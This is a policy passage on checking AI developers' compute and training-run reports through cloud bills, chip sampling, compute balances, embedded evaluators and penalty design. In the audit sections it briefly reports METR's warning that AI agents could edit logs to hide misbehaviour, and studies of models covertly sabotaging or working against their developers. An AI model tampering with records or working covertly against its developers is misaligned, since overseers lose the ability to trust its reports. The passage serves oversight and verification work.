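Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records of what they supplied. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that these providers should keep usage records for regulators, verify customers' claims about their work and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules. They doubt self-reporting is reliable enough, because companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

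Providers already collect billing data and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this data to tell whether a job trains a model or runs a finished one, and how much compute it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, providers cannot currently tell what data the customer trained a model on or whether they ran a particular safety test.

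Suppose the developer in the earlier ledger reports that it used 80,000 chips for 32 days, but its provider billed it for 100,000. At 40% utilisation, the other 20,000 chips could have performed 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold. They might also have been idle, because customers usually pay for reserved chips whether or not they use them. The bill therefore sets an upper limit on the compute, and the regulator can ask the developer what the other 20,000 chips were doing.

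A developer can also divide its work between providers. If two providers each supply half of a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each sees only 5.5 × 10²⁵, well below the Illinois threshold. The regulator has to add the records together and recognise subsidiaries that rent chips under other names. Executive Order 14110 would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to domestic customers above a compute threshold.

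Cloud records are weakest for the companies that matter most, because some leading developers run their own data centres and others have close partnerships with a provider. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had such a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had them with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customers. This would close a legal gap, but the records would still come from the developer's own corporate group. For these companies, a regulator also has to get evidence from the firms that sell chips and electricity.

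### Chip purchases, electricity and satellite images

A chipmaker's sales records give an upper bound on how many chips a developer owns. If suppliers delivered 130,000 chips and the developer lists 100,000, the unlisted 30,000 could perform about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a quarter at 40% utilisation. The developer may have sold them, which it can prove with resale contracts, or not yet installed them, which it can prove by showing an inspector the serial numbers.

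In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a detailed proposal for checking large training runs, Shavit (2023) considers it practical to track the most advanced data-centre chips because only a few companies make them. But suppliers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, and governments may be unable to locate many of them. A developer's purchase records also leave out chips it rents.

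Electricity use shows roughly how busy a site is. Suppose a working chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, while an idle one draws 0.5. If the developer claims that its chips were idle 30% of the time but actually kept them all working, the site will use about 24% more electricity than the claim implies. If it claims 5% idle time instead, the difference is about 3%, which a hot month could explain. Meter readings also don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

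Satellite images can help find sites that a developer has not declared, since a large data centre needs substations and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. Repeated images can also show that a building was in operation months before its owner reported it. The images don't show how many chips are inside or what the chips are doing.

Outsiders can try to estimate a model's training compute directly. Developers of closed models often withhold the details this requires, such as the numbers of parameters and tokens. An outsider might know the number of chips and the length of the run to within 25% each, and assume utilisation between 20% and 60%. The highest estimate would then be more than eight times the lowest. Outsiders could use that range to catch a report that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not to tell whether a model is just above or below a threshold.

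### A compute balance for one quarter

These records give the regulator an independent figure for the first term of a compute balance, the account of chip-hours suggested in the previous section:

*unexplained = available − (training + inference + research + maintenance + idle)*

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer customers. The figures below are for the example cluster over a 91-day quarter, and the declared uses are invented.

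| Line | Million chip-hours | Share | Evidence to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 218.4 | 100% | Purchase records and serial numbers |
| Declared training | 76.8 | 35% | Token counts and saved copies of the model |
| Inference | 80.0 | 37% | Customers' bills |
| Research | 30.0 | 14% | Job-scheduling logs and project budgets |
| Maintenance | 9.0 | 4% | Repair records and suppliers' invoices |
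| Idle | 11.7 | 5% | Electricity meter |
| Unexplained | 10.9 | 5% | |

At 40% utilisation, the cluster can perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the quarter, so the unexplained 5% is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough to train a model above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ but less than a sixth of 10²⁶. Even at the chips' peak speed, the unexplained hours could provide only 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the other lines are accurate, the balance rules out a hidden run of 10²⁶ within the quarter. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ as well, the regulator would need to reduce the unexplained share to about 3% at normal utilisation, or 1.3% at peak speed.

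A developer that hid training in a 5% gap in its compute accounts each quarter could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in the seventh quarter. A more careful developer would leave no gap by reporting the hidden run as inference or research, so the regulator has to test those entries even when the accounts balance.

The regulator can compare reported inference compute with sales. The ledger's model has 4 × 10¹¹ active parameters and needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it reads or writes. If customers paid for 3.6 × 10¹³ tokens, processing them took about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spread over 80 million chip-hours, this implies a utilisation of 10%. Chips often achieve lower utilisation when serving customers than when training, so 10% may be accurate, but if the same service ran at 20% the quarter before, the regulator should ask why it fell. The company's own use of its models needs a separate entry because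 it won't appear on customers' bills.

Research is the hardest line to check because nobody outside the company pays for it. Here it amounts to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would use nearly a quarter of that, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. The regulator can ask for a list of every research job above one million chip-hours, which could have at most 30 entries. If the developer split a large run into many small jobs to keep it off the list, each job would have to load the copy of the model saved by the one before it, and the storage logs would record this.

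### Sampling chips for hidden runs

Shavit's proposal would test the chips directly. It assumes a developer that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, and it relies on chips recording small pieces of evidence about the models they train. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The firmware also calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice matches only that copy, and saves it where the developer can't alter it. If the developer knew the timing, it could load false weights just before each copy.
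2. The developer keeps a training transcript for every model, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. It links each hash to a transcript.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of all the developer's chips. They visit the site or have the chips sent to a neutral one. They check each serial number, read the saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
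4. The developer and the inspectors confirm that training according to the transcript would have produced the recorded weights. They can then check whether the run followed the rules, for instance on total compute or type of data.

Shavit describes several obstacles to the last step. Repeating a whole run would take as much compute as the original. The developer won't want to reveal its data or weights, and small differences between chips prevent an exact repetition. Research on "proof-of-learning" partly addresses these obstacles by having a checker repeat only selected stretches of training between saved versions of the model. Doing this securely, without exposing the developer's secrets, was an open problem in 2023.

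The sampling itself is simple. If a share *q* of the chips took part in a hidden run and inspectors choose *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that took part is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.*

With *q* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. On the example cluster, 1% is 1,000 chips, which would take 289 days to reach the EU threshold at 40% utilisation. If only 0.1% of the chips had taken part, 300 inspections would have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 inspections for a 95% chance.

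The calculation assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a complete list. If the developer keeps 1,000 chips off the list and uses only those, no number of inspections of the other chips will find the run. Purchase records are therefore necessary to the scheme. The calculation also assumes that every chip used in the run carries evidence of it.

Shavit's own formula drops that last assumption and allows for repeated inspections during a long run:

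*s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × (M ÷ T)*

Here *s* is the number of chips to inspect every *M* days, and *p* is the desired chance of detection. The developer owns *C* chips, each of which can perform *a* operations per day and records an average of *f* weight copies per day. *H* is the compute threshold in the rule, and *T* is the length of the run in days. The fraction *H ÷ aTC* is the smallest share of the chips that could have performed *H* operations in *T* days. The term with *f* is the chance that a chip recorded at least one copy between inspections. If a chip records one copy every ten days on average and inspections are monthly, that chance is 95%.

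Shavit calculated examples for chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same as in the example cluster. To have a 90% chance of detecting a year-long run among 100,000 such chips, inspectors would need to examine 771 chips a year for a threshold of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 60 for a threshold of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because a larger run involves more chips.

These figures guarantee detection only of runs that reach twice the threshold. Weights recorded before the model passes the threshold don't prove a violation, since training could have stopped there. To catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in total, inspectors would have to use 5 × 10²⁵ in the formula. They would then check about 152 chips a year on the example cluster, or 13 a month. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so one could handle several such clusters.

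Monitoring the whole world would take far more people. Shavit estimated that covering ten million chips, each three times as fast, with a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP, would require roughly 232,000 inspections a year and 232 inspectors to carry them out. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Worldwide sampling would also help inspectors detect a run shared by several companies that each contributed a few chips, which they could easily miss if they examined one company at a time.

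The scheme covers only training. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model on unregistered hardware, so chip inspections can confirm the list of training runs in an interim report but not the deployment status of the resulting models.

### Signed measurements and workload classification

Inspectors could travel less if chips sent reliable measurements over the internet. In hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the firmware it is running. A regulator can check the signature to confirm that the statement came from that chip and wasn't changed in transit. If the chip is running approved firmware that keeps accurate logs, the regulator can trust the logs too.

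Firmware logging requires chips that reject unapproved firmware, block a return to older versions, and can sign and encrypt messages. The chipmaker would also have to refuse to approve any firmware without the logging function. NVIDIA set a precedent by using firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips. But a developer has unlimited physical access to its own chips, and specialists generally accept that a well-funded attacker can defeat such protections by opening the hardware. Shavit therefore keeps the physical inspections, because most of these attacks leave damage an inspector could see.

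A simpler measurement might be enough for interim reports. A signed count of each chip's busy hours would confirm the idle line of the compute balance without recording any weights. It would not show what the chip was doing, which workload classification is meant to determine.

Shavit saw no straightforward way to tell, from the chip, whether it was training a neural network or running something else, such as a climate model, so he expected that some chips would have to be exempt from logging. A year later, Heim and colleagues were more optimistic about what a provider could infer from data on the whole cluster, though they listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem. The two positions are compatible, because a provider can probably recognise an ordinary pre-training run that its owner isn't trying to hide, but a developer may fool the provider's classifier by adding pauses or odd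 traffic between chips.

Reinforcement learning makes classification harder even without deception. In the earlier ledger, four-sevenths of the reinforcement-learning compute went into producing attempts, which looks much like answering customer queries. A classifier could label most of that stage as inference, and the regulator would underestimate the model's training compute by 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

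A regulator starting in 2026 could use billing records and a compute balance immediately. Signed counts and chip sampling would have to begin as trials on newer hardware, because many older chips lack the necessary security features, which may be impossible to add.

### What the levels of audit can detect

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor depends on the company's word. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor assumes even less. The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter only at AAL-4.

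Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research and early trials.

An auditor at AAL-1 or AAL-2 might discover a major training run that a developer had hidden, perhaps because an employee mentioned it or a budget didn't add up, but could not assure anyone that there were no hidden runs. An interim report that has passed such an audit is therefore good evidence about the runs it lists, but much weaker evidence that the list is complete.

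In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, using the kind of evidence auditors have usually had. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by one of its own teams, answered written questions and let METR interview important staff. METR could test the report's reasoning, but all the evidence came through Anthropic, which could have left out an awkward document without METR noticing.

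The company might also be mistaken about its own records. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. An AI agent with permission to edit logs could make an interim report false without any employee knowing. Evidence held outside the company, such as a provider's bill, protects against both this tampering and human dishonesty.

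### Evaluators working inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could check an interim report against the original logs as soon as the company filed the report. By late November, Anthropic had made more progress towards providing this access than OpenAI.

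Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* says Faculty's evaluators would watch models during training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to staff. Critics objected to the choice because Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators wrote an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

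The right to publish was also in dispute. Anthropic's chief executive had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Proposed precautions included having company staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

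On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

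This is the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR. An evaluator would need at least middle-tier access to check an interim report, because someone who sees only one topic can't tell whether a list of training runs is complete. Because METR isn't allowed to see model architecture, it also couldn't calculate compute from the number of active parameters unless Anthropic supplied that number separately, but it could still use chip-hours.

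METR published a separate study of Anthropic's research on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work that began before the September promise. Anthropic provided data on training and compute, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR identified three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the company's recent acceleration. An outside organisation has therefore already examined the kind of information an interim report would contain, for models the public had never heard of.

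The public cannot repeat the check, however. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but defended the decision because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. Both concerns apply less to a regulator bound by confidentiality, which could read the full version.

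OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that the company linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
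- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, using saved versions of the model and monitoring records.
- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour after training.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and correct training runs.

METR could confirm several entries for one training run, but its task doesn't include looking for runs OpenAI hasn't mentioned. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo's access covers only models, periods and questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).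 Apollo says OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it was unfavourable.

Assessors also have limited access to people. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, though assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff help evaluators discover what they have missed. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

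The restrictions matter a great deal for interim reports because an employee who worked on an unlisted run is more likely to mention it in passing than to be on a list of people chosen to discuss something else. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting evaluators report suspected omissions directly to it without publishing them.

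Checking dates, chip-hours and permissions is also easier than most of what evaluators do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results are very hard to apply outside the settings in which evaluators obtained them. By contrast, someone checking a report can use access logs to establish a past fact, such as whether a model could start training runs on 1 September.

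### Handling a discrepancy

None of the laws described so far specifies what should happen when an interim report and outside evidence disagree. A regulator could use the procedure below, illustrated with the 10.9 million unexplained chip-hours from the compute balance.

1. **Preserve the evidence (day 1).** The regulator orders the developer to keep its scheduling logs, access logs and saved models for the quarter. Companies routinely delete such files to save space, so this has to come before any discussion of the cause.
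2. **Compare the definitions (days 1–3).** The regulator checks that both sources cover the same chips and dates. It finds that 20,000 chips were on the list from 1 January but started work on 8 January. This explains 3.4 million hours and leaves 7.5 million.
3. **Ask for an explanation (days 3–10).** The developer has seven days to reply in writing, with the signature of the person responsible for the clusters. It says that someone left a research job of 5.5 million hours out of the table.
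4. **Test the explanation (days 10–17).** The regulator or auditor asks for the job's logs and saved models, and speaks to the people who ran it. The provider's bill can confirm the hours. It can't confirm that the job was research, so the auditor has to find out what the job produced and whether the result became part of another model.
5. **Inspect (days 17–25).** If the explanation fails, inspectors visit the site without announcing which chips or records they will examine. Until chips can log weights, they have to rely on serial numbers, storage records and interviews.
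6. **Correct the record.** The developer files a correction that identifies the original entry, and the auditor decides whether the last audit's conclusion still holds.

The timetable is tight because the example cluster can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and a slower investigation could end after the run it was meant to detect had already finished.

If the developer's explanation is true, two million chip-hours remain unexplained. Even at peak speed, they could provide only 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, so the regulator can reasonably stop investigating. It should carry the remainder into the next balance, since another gap of the same size would bring the total to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. If a remainder is above a threshold by itself, the regulator can add it to the model with the highest total until the developer accounts for it, as suggested earlier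 for missing logs.

Shavit compares refusing to cooperate to refusing a financial audit, and would treat it as a sign of guilt. That seems too strong a rule to apply to every request. A developer may have good reason not to send its weights to a government office, so the regulator should first offer to examine them on the company's premises. But a developer that won't say which job used five million chip-hours has no comparable excuse, and the regulator should assume the job was a training run.

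Disagreements about incidents need a slightly different approach because there is no total to check the reports against. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A regulator with fewer than 80 incident reports on file could ask for a dated list of all 80, with OpenAI's reason for reporting or not reporting each one. The shortfall alone would not show that OpenAI had broken a reporting rule, since many of the incidents may have been too minor to qualify.

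## Reasons to misreport and how rules can answer them

An honest interim report can hurt a developer, because it may prompt a regulator's questions just before a launch or bring a model under stricter rules. The developer can avoid both without inventing figures, by filing late, choosing a favorable estimate or describing a model's use vaguely. Rules can leave less room for these tactics and make a misleading report worse for the developer than an honest one.

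### How reports mislead

The simplest way to misreport is to file late. A company that reports a training run only after the model is on sale avoids any questions that might have delayed the sale. A gap between the date of the notice and the dates in other records, such as the cluster reservation or the first day that staff had access, is a sign of late filing. Counting the deadline from a dated decision, as suggested earlier for EU notices, makes the delay easier to prove. The fine should grow with each day of delay, because a flat fine is the same after two days as after two months.

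Estimates just under a threshold are harder to challenge. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and the rules allow a 30% error. If a developer reports 9.9 × 10²⁵, the true total could be almost 1.3 × 10²⁶. One such estimate doesn't prove misreporting, but many estimates just below the same threshold are suspicious. A regulator could treat a model as over the threshold whenever the top of its error range exceeds it. With a 30% margin, the rule would apply to any reported total above 7.7 × 10²⁵. A developer that could show its logs were accurate to within 5% could report up to 9.5 × 10²⁵ before the rule applied, so it would benefit from keeping better records.

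A company can also divide a run between cloud providers or subsidiaries. The copy of SB 53 published by AGORA counts affiliates' revenue in its definition of a "large" developer, but defines a frontier developer by the computing power that one "person" has used or intends to use. On a literal reading, one subsidiary could pre-train the ledger's model and another could add the reinforcement learning, and neither would have used 10²⁶ FLOP. A court might reject that reading, but the law would be clearer if it counted all the computing power used to train a model, across every affiliate and provider. Signs of a divided run include a half-trained model that changes owner, and cloud bills at related companies that rise and fall together.

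Companies can easily relabel a deployment as a test because SB 53 does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment. If the "testers" pay, number in the thousands or never send back results, the test is probably a release. Reports should therefore give the number of users, what they pay and what the model may do for them, whatever the company calls the arrangement. The same problem arises with use inside the company. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers obtain approval before training and releasing frontier models, lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, first among five challenges. A company could also change a model's status just before a known reporting date, as Lehman Brothers did with its balance sheet, so the status form needs a dated log.

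Vague summaries carry less legal risk than precise ones. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement like "we continue to manage internal risks in line with our framework" is very hard to prove false. A summary is too vague if it would fit any company in any quarter. Rules can address this by requiring names, dates and numbers, and the word "none" where that is the answer.

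A report can also be so long that readers miss the important part. SB 53 allows a developer to put its transparency report inside a larger document, such as a system card (the technical description released with a new model). A regulator should be wary if a major change appears only once, far from the summary. The regulator could require a first page with fixed fields and treat anything missing from that page as unreported, even if an appendix explains it in full.

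### When a penalty deters

A company that considers only money will report honestly if

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from misreporting.*

Suppose that delaying a report is worth $10 million to a developer and that the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out. The penalty must then exceed $50 million to deter the delay. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the expected cost of one violation is no more than $200,000. Even a developer certain to be caught would come out $9 million ahead, so better detection would not solve the problem. The state would have to prove more than 50 separate violations, each penalized at the maximum, to exceed $50 million.

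Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty under SB 53, and only large frontier developers are liable for it. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must still report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

Earlier proposals set higher maximum penalties. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, one of many changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The version of New York's RAISE Act that both houses passed in 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to FPF's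 *California’s SB 53*. If training a model cost $1 billion in compute, the first penalty could have been as much as $100 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $20 million, twice the gain in the example.

The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. That is enough to deter misreporting that would gain the company $10 million if the chance of detection is above 1.7%.

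However, companies will base their decisions on the fine they expect, not the maximum. If the Commission usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, the same company would face $60 million, and the chance of detection would have to be about 17% to deter misreporting. The gain from misreporting may also be much larger than $10 million, which is about four and a half hours of revenue for a company with $20 billion a year. But a company caught misreporting may also lose customers and staff. These losses belong in the calculation, though nobody can reliably estimate them in advance.

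For late reports, a daily fine is better than a higher fixed one. If each day of delay is worth $500,000 and the chance of detection is 20%, a fine above $2.5 million a day removes the gain from a delay of any length.

Developers may fail to comply with a disclosure rule when there is no penalty, even if detection is certain. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on an official template. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no such summary from any leading developer, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anyone could see that the summaries were missing, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

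Blankvoort and colleagues assessed five summaries that other developers had published, and four passed, so the work itself was not the obstacle. The best came from Swiss AI, for its open model Apertus, and the only failure was Microsoft's summary for its Phi model. The researchers suspect that the leading companies were using the gap in enforcement to withhold information from competitors and the public. The companies may also have disagreed about what the law required, and some had published a paragraph or two about their data elsewhere. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on a reporting duty that nobody can yet enforce.

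### Lighter penalties for companies that report themselves

A regulator can get more honest reports without raising the penalty for hidden violations by fining companies less when they confess. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the discount should be. Suppose the fine for a hidden violation is $60 million and the chance of detection is 20%. A company that stays silent will pay $12 million on average, so confessing costs less if the fine after a confession is slightly below $12 million.

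The discount hardly weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule still faces a cost of about $12 million. But it leaves the regulator with less to check. Suppose the regulator receives 100 reports a year and examines 20% of them. If 30 of those reports would have hidden a violation and all 30 companies now confess, it needs to examine only 20% of the other 70, which cuts its examinations from 20 to 14. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they pay a known amount instead of risking a loss of $60 million. Kaplow and Shavell add that an early report can limit the harm, as when a company admits to a chemical spill in time for a clean-up.

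The discount has to be very large to work. If the regulator halved the fine to $30 million, a company would do better to stay silent and face an average fine of $12 million. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small for this reason. But a discount can also be too large. If the fine for confessing were $5 million, a company could delay its report on purpose, confess, and keep half of its $10 million gain.

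Even a well-chosen discount can fail. A company that wrongly believes its chance of being caught is 5% expects silence to cost it only $3 million, so it won't confess and pay $12 million. A company that doesn't know its engineers left a run off the list can't confess the omission. Confessions also mean more payments to collect. If an examination costs $100,000, each confession saves the regulator an average of $20,000 in checking, but the regulator has to collect a payment every time instead of one time in five. The scheme saves money only if collecting a payment costs less than $25,000, and a dispute with a large company's lawyers could easily cost more.

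Self-reporting also saves little enforcement effort where someone is watching anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of roadside police, who have to stay for other drivers even if one admits to speeding. An evaluator who reads a developer's logs every day is in the same position.

The main problem under SB 53 is the low maximum penalty. At a 20% chance of detection, the right penalty for a developer that confesses would be $200,000, and the developer could pay it and keep nearly all of a $10 million gain. California would have to raise the maximum before a discount for confessing could do much good, and should then offer the discount only to companies that confess before the state starts an inquiry. Kaplow and Shavell similarly argue that criminal suspects should get a large reduction when the police have little evidence and a small one when they have a lot.

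### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

If a developer hires the reviewer who checks its reports, the reviewer has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested a way around this problem. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on 473 industrial plants. Each plant had to submit a yearly pollution audit by an auditor it chose and paid. The researchers randomly selected about half the plants for a new system.

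| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Usual fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements used to judge auditors | None | 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, in the second year |

The usual fee was too low to pay for proper measurements at most of these plants, which suggests that some auditors had made up readings. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at plants under the usual system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low readings.

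Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people.

The experiment changed all the parts at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. With repeat measurements alone, for instance, a lenient auditor would still attract more customers. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

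The Illinois act deals with part of the problem by banning fees that depend on an audit's result, but the developer still hires the auditor. Gujarat's usual system also had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports, but the plant was still the auditor's customer.

For AI reports, the state could collect a fixed fee from each developer and assign reviewers at random. Six developers filing monthly compute tables would produce 72 tables a year, so repeating 20% of the reviews would add 14 or 15 checks a year. The second reviewer should start from a cloud provider's bills or other outside records where possible, because rechecking the developer's own logs could repeat the same error. The engineers in Gujarat avoided this by taking new samples from the plant. Finding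 enough qualified reviewers who don't already work for one of the developers is the harder problem.

### Trust and verification in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom had requested, brought the phrase "trust but verify" into California's AI policy. It called for more disclosure by companies, paired with outside evaluation, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the ground that the bill put this principle into practice through disclosure instead of detailed technical rules.

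Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) disagrees, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has no systematic way to verify whether companies keep their commitments, so the state will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also objects that the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework saying it does almost nothing about these risks, or replace an inconvenient promise with a weaker one.

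The bill's history supports the complaint about verification. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but late amendments removed them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law therefore relies more on trusting disclosures than on verifying them, although Bommasani and colleagues had treated independent checks as an essential companion to disclosure.

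The best defence of SB 53 is that legislators did not know enough in 2025 to write good detailed rules. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can lock in bad policies and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. They think the law's reports will produce the evidence for better rules. They also want stronger outside evaluation, so they disagree with ARI mainly about whether the law is a good start without it.

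This defence depends on the reports being accurate. If companies describe their risks selectively, the state will base its next rules on selective evidence. Even if legislators were not ready to require full audits, a few random checks from the start would show how far to trust the other reports.

### Developers' objections

In 2025 the business groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly sent legislators a list of objections to SB 53. They called the quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. They argued that without very strong protection, the law could make the public less safe.

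Collecting less information, as suggested earlier for training reports, would limit the damage from a theft. For published documents, SB 53 already lets companies remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The business groups would prefer not to justify each removal, but the duty to explain is worth keeping because without it an outsider could not tell whether a company had removed something to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

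Reported information could reach a developer's rivals as well as thieves. *Certified Safe* recommends strict security for a regulator's information and staff, to protect competition and keep companies willing to give the regulator access. Staff are the weaker point, since an official who has read every developer's training plans would be a valuable recruit for any of them. A waiting period before officials can join a developer would reduce this risk, but it might make it harder for the state to hire experts.

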